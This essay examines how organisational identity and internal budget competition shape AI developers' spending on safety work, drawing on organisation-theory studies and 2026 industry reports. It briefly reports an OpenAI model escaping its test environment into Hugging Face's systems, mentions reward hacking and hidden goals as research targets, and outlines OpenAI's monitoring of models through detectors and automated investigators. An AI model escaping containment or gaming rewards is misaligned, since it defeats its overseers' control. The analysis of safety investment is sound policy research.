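# How organisational identity and budget competition shape investment in safety work inside AI developers

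## What safety work costs an AI developer and who decides

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have limited compute (the processing capacity used to train models, run experiments and serve customers), skilled staff and time. Most of these resources go to capability research, which is meant to make models more capable, and to running finished models for customers. Some go to safety work, which is meant to reduce harm from AI systems.

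OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits everyone. A non-profit foundation still controls it, but the company now earns its money from ChatGPT, which has around a billion users, and from selling its models to businesses. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2020, in part, according to Fortune, because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by how much they use its Claude models, according to The Indian Express (2026), reporting on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. The seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes after that sale.

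Google formed its Google DeepMind division in 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London lab founded to build artificial general intelligence. Google's search advertising and cloud business fund the division. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also uses advertising revenue to fund Meta Superintelligence Labs, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up in 2025 to build what he calls personal superintelligence. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the declared aim of understanding the universe. It is now SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it sells its own models and rents computing capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google.

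### What each kind of safety work uses

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human control. Much of it consists of training runs. A researcher who suspects that a model has learned to score well without doing the task (reward hacking) has to change the training and run it again to find out. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models, so this cost should grow as the models do. Other safety research costs less. Anthropic counts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as safety work alongside alignment and evaluations. In its view, safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para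 comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Running them takes some compute and some skilled people, but the delay after a bad result is often a larger burden. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI tested Astra, then unreleased, and could not rule out that it had reached the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards, then obliged the company to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

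Safeguards against misuse, such as filters on what a model will answer, checks on who is using it, and bans, can cost a developer sales. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, and The Indian Express notes that the company keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. Faster enforcement would end some of that revenue sooner.

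Monitoring means watching what models do while they work, including when the company uses them internally. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI said the monitoring overhead was roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies considerably between workloads.

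Security work protects models from theft and keeps them from reaching systems they should not touch. Good engineers are its scarcest resource. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers onto securing its own systems. Some of its best engineers had already spent part of the year building a stronger test environment. Security work can also delay training. Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

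Safety work depends on someone having the authority to stop a run. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A developer gives up nothing by granting this authority until someone uses it, but the losses can then be large. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

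### Why compute is the tightest constraint

A company can reassign an engineer overnight, but new computing capacity takes longer to arrive, and developers have to book much of it years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. OpenAI's capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But in September 2026 Brockman still described the company as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to drop products, including its video generator Sora. Google makes its own chips, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also called the company compute constrained in the near term.

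Compute also limits what the other resources are worth. Researchers without it cannot find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli borrows a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

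Under the formula, a group that doubles its staff without adding compute makes about 46% more progress, while one that keeps its staff but loses half its compute makes about 27% less. The exponents describe AI research in general, and some safety research probably depends less on compute than the exponents imply. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's statement that part of its safety research relies more on human expertise. Still, if a safety team hires without getting more compute, each new hire will add less than the one before.

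Capability research, customers and safety all compete for this compute, and customers have been taking a growing share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025, whereas most went to R&D in 2024. Brockman complained around the end of 2025 that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Research projects also displace one another. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that one large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some other research for about three months, and that some people gave up their projects. The Star published the report as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026).

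In the same report, Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher, says that inside Google "every TPU has three suitors" (a TPU is Google's own AI chip). The report describes competition among paying customers, Google's search and cloud units, and DeepMind's researchers, but does not name safety as a competitor. According to the description of Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), a podcast interview, Anthropic's finance chief divides compute among model development, internal use and customer demand, again without naming safety. Safety teams at both companies presumably get their compute from the research share, so they would compete first with capability researchers and only indirectly with customers. Rao also spoke of a minimum for model development that Anthropic will not go below even if customers suffer, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*,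 an unofficial summary of an interview with him. Such a minimum protects research compute from customer demand, but the next big training run could still take compute away from safety research.

### Who decides, and how often

The total compute available to a developer depends largely on long contracts, which chief executives and finance chiefs negotiate and boards approve. The way that compute is divided changes much faster. Anthropic holds daily meetings to allocate it. Google describes its allocation process as ongoing, and Pichai has said that the company's leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models.

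Below that level, the heads of research matter most. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often got no credits, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts can be true, since much long-term research is on language models.

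Firms differ in how many competing claims on resources one person settles. *OpenAI's executive exodus has one big winner* reports that by August 2026 Brockman had day-to-day control of all four arms of OpenAI, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, worked on the company's direction and its planned share sale. At Google, Pichai and Hassabis told their staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over DeepMind that month. He would run model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and report to Pichai. Pichai is responsible for both DeepMind and the cloud business, so a dispute between them has to go up to him.

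Boards seldom allocate compute themselves, but they can replace the people who do. Some developers have unusual boards. At Anthropic, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to appoint a majority of directors. Safety frameworks guide managers by setting out in advance what a test result would require, as OpenAI had done before Astra's results came in.

### A safety team's budget and the costs that others bear

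A safety team has its own budget, made up of salaries and the compute its head can assign. Outsiders usually look for this number, and Anthropic has published a figure close to it, reporting that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Many of the losses described above would not appear in such a budget. When OpenAI stopped research jobs until engineers could move them to safer systems, the research groups lost that time. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Other engineering projects lost the engineers who moved to security, and when a release is delayed, the people who sell the product bear the loss.

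Safety work can easily take more from other teams than from the safety team's own budget. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research and gives its safety team 6 of them. If another 40 units go to running monitored models, a monitoring overhead of 20% comes to 8 units, more than the safety team's entire allocation. The example is invented, and it combines a compute share from Anthropic with a monitoring overhead from OpenAI, but it gives an idea of the proportions. Conversely, a company could pay for a large and distinguished safety team and never let its findings delay a launch.

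Executives can keep a safety team small by leaving its requests unanswered. Making a capability group stop a training run, or a product group wait a month, is harder because someone has to overrule a colleague who has targets to meet.

Safety work is hard to account for exactly because some work makes a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic counted compute that served both purposes equally as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, so its 6% figure is a low estimate. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also count doubtful cases as capability work. They want a definition that regulators could use to slow AI progress, and they fear that companies would relabel capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute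 Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job by type, with monitoring as its own type. Such a log would reveal at least one of the hidden costs, the compute used for monitoring. Without one, outsiders have to rely on remarks such as Brockman's to Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", which came without a figure.

### The question

These AI developers build similar models with similar methods and hire from one another. Why does one fund safety work more than another, or more in one year than in the next?

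One explanation for how much a developer spends on safety is organisational identity, meaning what members take to be central, lasting and distinctive about their organisation. On this view, a company whose staff believe it exists to make AI safe will fund safety work that a rival with the same income and evidence would skip, and will keep funding it even when that hurts the business. Another explanation is budget competition, in which safety work gets whatever its advocates can win from other units. Its share then falls when customers or a big training run need more resources, whatever staff believe about the company's purpose.

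A simpler explanation is that firms respond to risk as they see it. OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 seem to fit. After one model broke out and another looked dangerous in tests, the company moved engineers and compute within weeks. If perceived risk alone explains safety spending, that spending should follow the evidence of danger in much the same way at every developer, and a company's founding purpose and the bargaining among its units should make little difference.

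## How an organisation's identity directs its spending

According to the theory of organisational identity, people decide what deserves money partly by asking what kind of organisation they work for. Staff at different developers may answer differently, which is a reason to expect that two developers with the same test results will spend different amounts on safety.

### What counts as an identity

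The usual definition of organisational identity comes from Stuart Albert and David Whetten's 1985 book chapter *Organizational Identity*, which set the criteria as "central, enduring and distinctive". *Stuart Albert*, a page about the chapter from the podcast Talking About Organizations, describes these criteria as claims that the organisation has a certain character at its core, that it differs from other organisations, and that its present continues its past.

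Whetten later suggested testing whether an attribute is central by asking whether the organisation's history would have been different without it. Enduring attributes are ones members see as deeply ingrained, sometimes as untouchable, so a slogan adopted this year does not qualify. Distinctive attributes set the organisation apart, so employing safety researchers does not give an AI developer a safety identity if its rivals employ them too, as they do. Its staff would have to believe that safety work is essential to what the company is, will still be essential in ten years, and sets the company apart from its competitors.

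An identity also puts an organisation in a category. Foreman and Whetten, in *The Identity Paradox and an Expanded Framework of Organizational Identity*, give the example of a public hospital that is the only locally owned one in its region. This makes it different from other hospitals, but people still expect it to do what hospitals do. Similarly, an AI developer whose staff think it unusually careful is still a technology company, and investors expect technology companies to release products and grow.

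Albert and Whetten also described hybrid identities, which join two purposes that organisations usually keep apart. Their example was the university, which resembles both a church and a business. *Taking Hybridity for Granted* describes hybridity as a combination of core elements that may conflict. Both elements have to be core, so an oil company that runs a small charity does not have a hybrid identity. Its staff would still recognise the company without the charity.

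Hybrid organisations have particular difficulty with budgets. Suppose a university's department of ancient languages has four students. Members who think of the university as a kind of church would keep the department, because they think the money is for preserving learning. Members who think of it as a business would close it. Better figures on costs and enrolment would not settle the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a public mission with a business, so if they have hybrid identities, the theory predicts repeated disputes over safety spending rather than steady support for it.

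### From identity to budget

Most budget requests start with someone noticing a problem. *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"* (Tripsas, 2009) describes identity as a filter, meaning that members notice and interpret outside events in ways that fit what they already believe about their organisation. If a model misleads users in a test, staff who see their company as a maker of products may record a defect and patch it before launch. Those who think the company exists to make AI safe may instead ask why training produced a misleading model, and request compute to find out.

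If Tripsas is right, a company's identity partly shapes how much risk its staff perceive. Staff who do not look for a danger can honestly report seeing little of it. Anyone comparing two developers therefore needs to examine the evidence available to each, rather than how worried their leaders said they were.

Identity also affects which proposals need defending. In Tripsas' account, it comes with shared beliefs about what an organisation of that kind may legitimately do. Managers cannot work out the return on every proposal, and for much safety research nobody could, so their decisions depend heavily on what seems natural for the organisation. At a company with a safety identity, a team that wants compute to search a model for hidden goals does not have to explain how the work will earn money. At a company that sees itself as a consumer business, the same team probably would, and might argue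 that customers prefer models they can trust.

Identity also affects budgets more slowly, through hiring and promotion. People who care about safety apply to companies known for it, interviewers favour them, and some of them eventually run the meetings where compute is divided up. This can help an identity outlast the founders, but fast growth can weaken it. If a developer doubles its staff in a year, at least half its people are new by the end, and many of them may have come for the pay or for the chance to work on the strongest models.

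People also come to see themselves partly through the organisation they belong to. If its leaders cut something that members think is central, they can feel betrayed, and they may protest or leave. This makes the cut more damaging to the company, especially in a field where a few hundred people have the skills that every company wants. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its priorities, as described above. However, staff can only object to cuts they know about. Everyone hears when a company closes a safety team, but only the team itself may know that its request for compute was refused. Identity should therefore protect safety teams from closure better than it protects their compute.

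### Three field studies

In a 1991 study, Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich traced how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey dealt with homeless people in its buildings from 1982 to 1989. They interviewed managers and employees of the agency, which ran three airports, bridges, tunnels, a large Manhattan bus terminal and, at the time, the World Trade Center. According to Hollingsworth's *Real World Case Study*, a textbook summary of the research, employees most often described the agency as professional and technically expert, and said it was not a social services agency. They also called it ethical, committed to the region, good at fixing things, and a family that deserved loyalty.

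More homeless people began to use the bus terminal in 1982, after the closure of cheap hotels had put hundreds of men on the street. The agency had just enlarged and refurbished the terminal. Its managers treated the homeless people as a police matter and evicted them under an anti-loitering law. By 1985 homeless people were also using the airports and the World Trade Center. Managers now had to budget for the problem, but they still aimed to remove people, and at the bus terminal they looked for social services agencies to take them.

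The policy changed after 1987. That year New York City repealed the anti-loitering law, and crack cocaine increased the number of homeless people. The police union, which was in a contract dispute with the agency, gave the press unflattering stories about the agency. The agency set up a central Homeless Project Team and paid for research, and by 1988 it was funding construction of two drop-in centres. When the city was reluctant to run them, staff became resigned to handling the problem themselves, and even began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 they had come to see the agency as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless.

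Identity explains the order of these responses fairly well. Managers tried policing, then tried to pass the problem to others, and only then accepted it as their own, which makes sense if they believed social services were someone else's job. Identity explains the timing less well. In 1987 the agency lost the law it had used to evict people, so managers would have needed a new plan even if they had never thought about identity. Employees also listed enough traits to fit almost any decision. If the agency had built shelters in 1982, a researcher could have credited its ethics and its habit of fixing things.

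Tripsas studied one company over its entire history and found that technologies were hard to profit from when they did not fit what people expected of a firm with its identity. First, the identity shaped what members noticed, so they could miss the opportunity altogether. Second, managers who tried to change the identity to make room for the technology struggled because routines, procedures and beliefs had grown up around the old one, including the beliefs of people outside the company. Safety research could face the same two obstacles at a developer that staff think of as a product company.

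Comparing firms with different identities that faced the same opportunity gives better evidence of identity's effect than one company's history does. In eye care, the American retail arm of Luxottica, which sells glasses, passed up laser eye surgery because its managers saw the business as an eyewear company. Bausch & Lomb made contact lenses but defined itself as an eye health company, and it developed its own laser treatment. Surgery threatened both firms' sales, so the threat alone does not explain their different choices, but their technical skills might.

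The members of an organisation can also disagree about what it is. *When Cymbals Become Symbols* (Glynn, 2000), a field study of the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, examines how a musicians' strike in 1996 exposed a latent conflict over the orchestra's identity. The musicians stressed artistic excellence and the administrators stressed economic utility, and each group wanted the orchestra to allocate its resources accordingly. Glynn traced these positions to the values of the two professions. The groups' claims about identity also accounted for their different views of the orchestra's core strengths.

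Of the three cases, the orchestra is most like an AI developer, because a developer's alignment researchers and sales staff also bring the values of different professions. But it is hard to separate belief from self-interest when people dispute what an organisation is for. A violinist who argues that the orchestra exists for art is also arguing for spending on violinists. Similarly, an alignment researcher who says that the company exists to make AI safe may be arguing for more compute for alignment. It would be better evidence of a shared identity if people argued against their own interests, for example if capability researchers offered some of their compute for safety work.

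### When a professed identity changes little

An organisation's leaders can profess an identity that has little effect on its daily work. Organisation theorists call this gap decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why it can last. Organisations need the support of investors, employees, courts and governments, and they win some of it by having the departments and policies that people consider proper. Those departments may not improve efficiency, and may even reduce it. Managers therefore keep the formal structure, let the work follow practical needs, and avoid checking too closely whether the two match.

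They give safety departments as an example. Once people expect large organisations to have one, an organisation without one can be accused of negligence. No-smoking signs also protect an organisation from this charge, even if nobody enforces them. They add that accountants assign a value to safety departments whether or not the departments contribute measurably to output.

Decoupling can be expensive. Meyer and Rowan point out that a university gains prestige and grants by hiring a Nobel Prize winner, even though it gets less teaching for its money. An AI developer that pays for a distinguished safety team but never lets it delay a launch would also be decoupled, however large the team's budget.

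In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations rely more on formal structures adopted for legitimacy when their output is hard to judge. A customer can easily compare the price and coding ability of two models, but it is much harder to tell whether alignment research has prevented an accident. A developer might therefore manage capability research strictly, by results, and leave safety work largely unexamined.

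The theory also predicts that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper while differing in practice, and that they will try to limit inspection. Meyer and Rowan write that hospitals treat patients but try to ignore data on how many they cure. An AI developer would do something similar if it reported how many evaluations it ran but not how often a bad result changed a release.

Leaders who recognise the gap can promise reform, but Meyer and Rowan note that in doing so they admit the present structure is inadequate. A promise of more safety spending could have the same effect, since it gives staff a standard by which to criticise the current budget.

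Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan think that people's confidence in formal structures is not fraudulent, and that committed staff often work informally to make things succeed. Even a safety identity that leaders adopted for appearances could have some effect, because a company that advertises for people who care about safety will hire some of them. The size of that effect at AI developers would have to be measured, since Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and relies heavily on examples from schools and hospitals.

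### Circular reasoning and convenient rewriting

Arguments about identity easily become circular, as when someone says that a company funds safety work because it has a safety identity, then cites the funding as proof of that identity. The vagueness of the concept makes this worse. Foreman and Whetten defend the concept but acknowledge that some critics wonder whether it is too ambiguous to be of much use in social science. They propose a stricter definition, under which a feature belongs to an organisation's identity only if it helps to establish how the organisation is similar to and different from others, or itself at other times.

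A stricter definition helps, but a researcher could still pick out the relevant features after seeing the budget. It would be safer to establish the identity first, from evidence unrelated to spending, and then look at what the company funds. That evidence could be founding documents, what recruiters tell applicants, or how staff describe the company in surveys. Dutton and Dukerich did ask employees to describe the Port Authority, but their research ended in 1989, after the main spending decisions, so some of the answers may have reflected what the agency had already done.

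Another objection is that leaders can change an identity when it becomes inconvenient. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) argue in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* that identity is fluid rather than enduring, because it and the organisation's image keep influencing each other. The Port Authority's experience seems to support this. Within seven years, people who had said that they did not work for a social services agency were proud of what they did for the homeless. Much of the spending came before they changed their minds.

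Gioia and colleagues think this instability is useful because it helps organisations change. Grimes, Williams and Zhao report in *Anchors Aweigh* that some scholars see mission drift as necessary for adaptation and survival. But a safety budget that depends on identity is less secure if the identity can shift. Executives might persuade their staff that the company's real purpose had always been to put AI in everyone's hands. A company could also keep saying that safety came first while changing what it meant by "safety", from keeping control of highly capable systems to stopping a chatbot from being rude.

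Tripsas' findings suggest that rewriting an organisation's identity is harder than it looks. Executives can replace a mission statement in a day, but the people who joined because of the old one still work there, and customers still expect what it promised. For the theory to hold, identity only has to change more slowly than budgets, and some developers reallocate compute every day. The order of events also helps to show whether identity directed the spending. If a company gives a new account of its purpose only after it has moved the money, identity did not direct that decision.

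An organisation's apparent safety identity could also be little more than its founders' preferences. The two explanations predict much the same spending until the founders leave or lose control. After that, a real identity should make it difficult for their successors to cut safety work.

### Predictions that could fail

A fair test of whether identity directs spending needs a developer whose staff already saw safety as central to the company before its budget came under pressure, for example from a shortage of money or compute. Suppose the developer expects 1,000 units of research compute and promises 60 of them to safety work, but receives only 800 in total. If it cut every team's compute by the same percentage, safety work would get 48 units and its share of research compute would stay at 6%.

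If identity directs spending, safety work should keep more than 48 units, because managers would look elsewhere for savings first. They might even set a minimum for safety work, like the one Anthropic's finance chief has described for model development. If safety teams instead have to compete with other units for money, and have weaker advocates than the next big training run, they should end up with fewer than 48. A fall in the safety share at a company with a well-documented safety identity would count against the theory. An equal cut would be harder to interpret, because it could reflect either a weak identity or a wish to avoid argument.

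The theory's prediction is less obvious when a rival releases a better model. Staff might believe that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to influence how others build AI. The same identity could then justify moving compute from safety work to capability research, and the theory would fit whatever the company did. To avoid this, the prediction has to be that the rival's release alone will not lead the company to cut its safety share or relax its safety framework. The prediction fails if the company does either within a few months of the release without new evidence that its models are less dangerous than it had thought.

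A rival might instead move ahead on safety, for example by publishing better safeguards. Staff who believe that safety distinguishes their company would probably find this uncomfortable and press for more spending, even if no customer had asked for it. At a company without that identity, managers would have little reason to react unless the rival's safeguards began to win business.

A safety finding that gives a company reason to delay a product would also test for decoupling. A decoupled company might praise its safety team, and perhaps enlarge it, but would still launch on time. At a company whose identity does direct its spending, the product group would accept the delay and the lost sales. An ambiguous result, such as a moderate rise in deceptive behaviour that outsiders are unlikely to discover, is a better test than a frightening one, because any management that understood a frightening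 result might stop the launch. If developers with very different identities respond to ambiguous results in the same way, identity probably does not determine how much they are willing to lose for safety.

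## How units inside a firm compete for a budget

Two managers can agree fully on their company's purpose and still compete for the same chips. Each is responsible for one unit's results, knows that unit's needs best, and may sincerely believe its work is more important. Political scientists and management scholars have studied such contests since the 1960s, mostly in governments, universities and manufacturing firms. Much of their research suggests that a safety team would start at a disadvantage.

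### Last year's figure

In the early 1960s the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky found that nobody in Washington reviewed the whole federal budget each year. Officials had too many programmes to consider and no agreed way of comparing them, so they took most of last year's figure as settled and argued over the increase. In 1966 he, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster put this into equations. In the simplest version, leaving out random variation,

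this year's request = β × last year's appropriation

this year's appropriation = α × this year's request

If an agency always asks for 10% more than it last received (β = 1.10) and Congress always grants 95% of the request (α = 0.95), the agency's budget will grow by 4.5% a year, regardless of how well it does its work.

Wanat (1974) separated mandatory requests, which agencies cannot avoid making, from requests for programmes they wanted. Congress granted the mandatory ones almost automatically, and these small increases were enough to explain why requests always rose. The correlations therefore do not show that agencies pad their requests because they expect cuts. At an AI developer, compute for customers with signed contracts is close to mandatory, but a proposal to study deception in models is optional, so someone has to argue for it.

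A steady total budget can also hide large changes in its parts. *Incrementalism in Appropriations* examined the US federal budget at several levels of detail and found many large changes, especially at the finer levels. A safety team's allocation is a small part of a developer's research budget, so the head of research could report steady growth in a year when that allocation halved.

Basing a budget on last year's figure also protects a team less when the company is growing fast. Suppose a safety team has 6 of a company's 100 units of compute, and the total triples in a year, roughly OpenAI's recent pace. If the team's allocation doubles to 12 units, its head may be satisfied, even though the team's share has fallen from 6% to 4%.

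### Coalitions and slack

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that individuals have goals but groups do not. They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. Bell (1985), in *Some Theoretical Implications of Power, Resource Allocation, and Theories of Action*, says such a coalition can hold together without ever agreeing on which goal matters most, by attending to different goals at different times. Its members concentrate on short-term issues, usually look for solutions only when a specific problem comes up, and try the simplest methods first. An AI developer run this way would do most of its safety work after something had gone wrong, and would patch its models before reconsidering how it trains them.

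Disagreement is easier to tolerate when an organisation has slack, meaning resources beyond what it needs to keep its current commitments. Cyert and March noted that firms use slack for such things as paying higher dividends or wages than they have to. An executive can approve a safety project without taking resources from another team only while slack remains. A developer can have plenty of money and still have no slack in compute, and Brockman described OpenAI as bottlenecked on it.

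People do not fight over every budget. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget*, a field study of how managers set a data-processing department's staff budget, found less bargaining than its hypotheses had predicted. But the study covered only one department's salary budget. Compute is easier to fight over because executives can move it between teams within a day.

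### Why projects need a sponsor

In 1970, Joseph Bower of Harvard Business School published a study of how a large company chose its investments. Specialists close to the work proposed projects, and top management approved nearly every proposal that reached it. Most of the selection happened between these two stages, when middle managers decided which projects to back. Bower called this backing "impetus". Top managers judged a proposal largely by the record of the manager backing it, so middle managers had reason to choose projects that were likely to succeed soon. Other projects were usually dropped without anyone formally rejecting them.

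Robert Burgelman, who studied new ventures inside a large firm in the early 1980s, found that they needed champions at more than one level. One person had to push the product, and someone more senior had to persuade top management that the venture belonged in the company's strategy.

His later work on Intel is more relevant to compute. In the early 1980s, the chipmaker allocated factory capacity to the products that earned the highest margin per unit of capacity. Following this rule, middle managers moved production from memory chips to microprocessors, although the company's leaders still thought of Intel as a memory company. By the time the leaders decided to leave the main memory business in 1985, most of the capacity had already gone to other products. Identity delayed the official decision but did not keep the factories making memory. Similarly, a developer that allocated compute by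 revenue per chip would leave alignment research with almost none, even if every executive thought safety was central to the company.

### Power in university budgets

Universities are convenient places to study budget competition because they have many departments and keep records of what each one teaches and receives. In a 1974 article, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik examined how the University of Illinois divided its general funds among 29 departments over 13 years. They chose general funds because administrators had more discretion over them than over money that came with conditions. They measured power by asking each department head to rate every department on an eight-point scale and by counting each department's seats on important committees. The two measures agreed fairly well, with the heads' ratings correlating at 0.62 with seats on the university's research board and at 0.61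 with seats on all the committees.

Pfeffer and Salancik found that university departments with heavier teaching loads received more of the general funds, and so did departments with more power. The effect of power remained after they controlled for workload, national rank and number of faculty. The more powerful a department was, the less its resources depended on its workload and on student demand.

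In a second article that year, the same researchers found that outside money was the best predictor of a department's power. The heads' ratings correlated at 0.76 with the proportion of a department's faculty paid from restricted funds, such as research grants, at 0.72 with the proportion of restricted funds it received, and at only 0.14 with undergraduate teaching. According to Bell, the heads ranked outside grants fifth among six criteria for dividing the budget, so most of them apparently did not think that bringing in money should count for so much.

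Salancik and Pfeffer also expected power to matter most for resources that were scarce and important to many departments. Department heads rated graduate fellowships highest on both counts, and the correlation between these fellowships and research board seats was 0.90, against 0.31 for summer faculty fellowships. But the board made some of the awards itself, so a seat on it may have been a direct way to get them. When the researchers measured power by the heads' ratings instead and controlled for objective criteria, the correlation for graduate fellowships was only 0.25.

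Hills and Mahoney (1978) tested the effect of scarcity by comparing increases in the discretionary budgets of 30 units at the University of Minnesota in good and lean years between 1964 and 1975. In the good years, workload had a clear positive effect, and having an advisory board of outsiders had a smaller one. In the lean years of 1971 to 1974, the effect of workload disappeared and the effect of an outside board tripled. Seats on university committees did not help in either period, perhaps because these committees did not allocate money, but the result also suggests that outside allies help a unit more than committee seats do when money is short. The analysis explained only about a quarter of the variation in either period.

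Pfeffer and Moore (1980) repeated the Illinois research with 20 departments at each of two University of California campuses. Departments with more grant money and more students had more committee seats, and those with more seats received larger budgets after allowing for enrolment. Power again had a stronger effect at the campus where resources were scarcer.

This evidence does not prove that power causes large budgets, since a large budget also lets a department hire people who win grants and sit on committees. *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* proposes a model in which power brings resources that help maintain it. If that is right, a unit that starts out weak may stay weak, even if no one in the company bears it ill will.

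At an AI developer, the units that build and sell models bring in the outside money. A safety team is more like a university department with a heavy undergraduate teaching load. Everyone agrees the work has to be done, but it gives the department little influence.

### How customers steer investment

Customers can indirectly affect how a firm spends its budget. In a 1996 article, Christensen and Bower traced how disk drive makers responded to changes in technology. They combined data from industry magazines with interviews of managers, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*. The established firms led the adoption of every new technology that appealed to their existing customers, but almost always failed with technologies that did not. Smaller drives, for example, at first held too little data for large computers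 but suited new kinds of machine.

Engineers at the established firms often built the first prototypes of the new drives, so a lack of technical skill does not explain why these firms fell behind. The firms showed the drives to their existing customers, who were not interested, so managers put money into improving what those customers already bought. New companies, many of them founded by people who had left the established firms, sold the drives in small markets. The technology improved until mainstream customers wanted it too, and the established firms then brought out their old prototypes, often too late.

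Bower's idea of impetus helps explain the managers' decisions. A manager who wanted to back a disk drive with no customers had no orders to show top management. Much alignment research has the same problem. Nobody is yet buying a method for finding hidden goals in models far more capable than today's, whereas a large bank might demand a misuse filter before signing a contract.

Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation grew out of the disk drive research, but it claims much more and has weaker evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that the few published quantitative tests do not confirm the theory and suggest that most managers respond effectively to such threats. Christensen replied that the statistical measures were too blunt. All but one of the 17 firms making disk drives in 1976 had failed or been acquired by 1995,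 but so many newcomers also failed (109 of the 129 that entered during those years) that listening to existing customers was clearly not the only cause of failure. For budgets, the relevant finding is that managers moved resources towards what current customers wanted, whether or not their firms later failed.

### Why safety teams bargain from weakness

A product team can point to its sales, but a safety team's best results are accidents that did not happen, which are hard to show. If a developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and its safety team cuts this to 1%, the chance of getting through ten years without an accident rises from about 82% to about 90%. The company would probably have had a clean record either way, so an executive who doubted that the team was useful could still doubt it after ten years without an accident. Those years might even count against the team,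 because they make the danger look small.

The returns on safety research are also late and uncertain. Some alignment research will pay off only with models that nobody has built yet, and some will fail. A firm that discounts future gains at 15% a year values a benefit five years away at half its eventual size, before allowing for the chance of failure. Managers who sponsor the research have a further reason to hesitate, since they may have changed jobs before it succeeds. A colleague who backs a new coding product could have results within months.

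Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people outside the company. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would suffer most of the harm. The developer might face lawsuits, lost customers and a damaged reputation, but its losses could easily be smaller than the harm to everyone else. Rivals can also use published safety research without paying for it. A company that counts only its own gains will therefore spend less on safety than the public would want, even if its executives judge the risks correctly.

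A safety team may also have trouble finding allies. Other units may regard safety as someone else's job, as the Port Authority's managers did with homelessness. A product manager whose launch the team has delayed has little reason to support it in the next budget talks.

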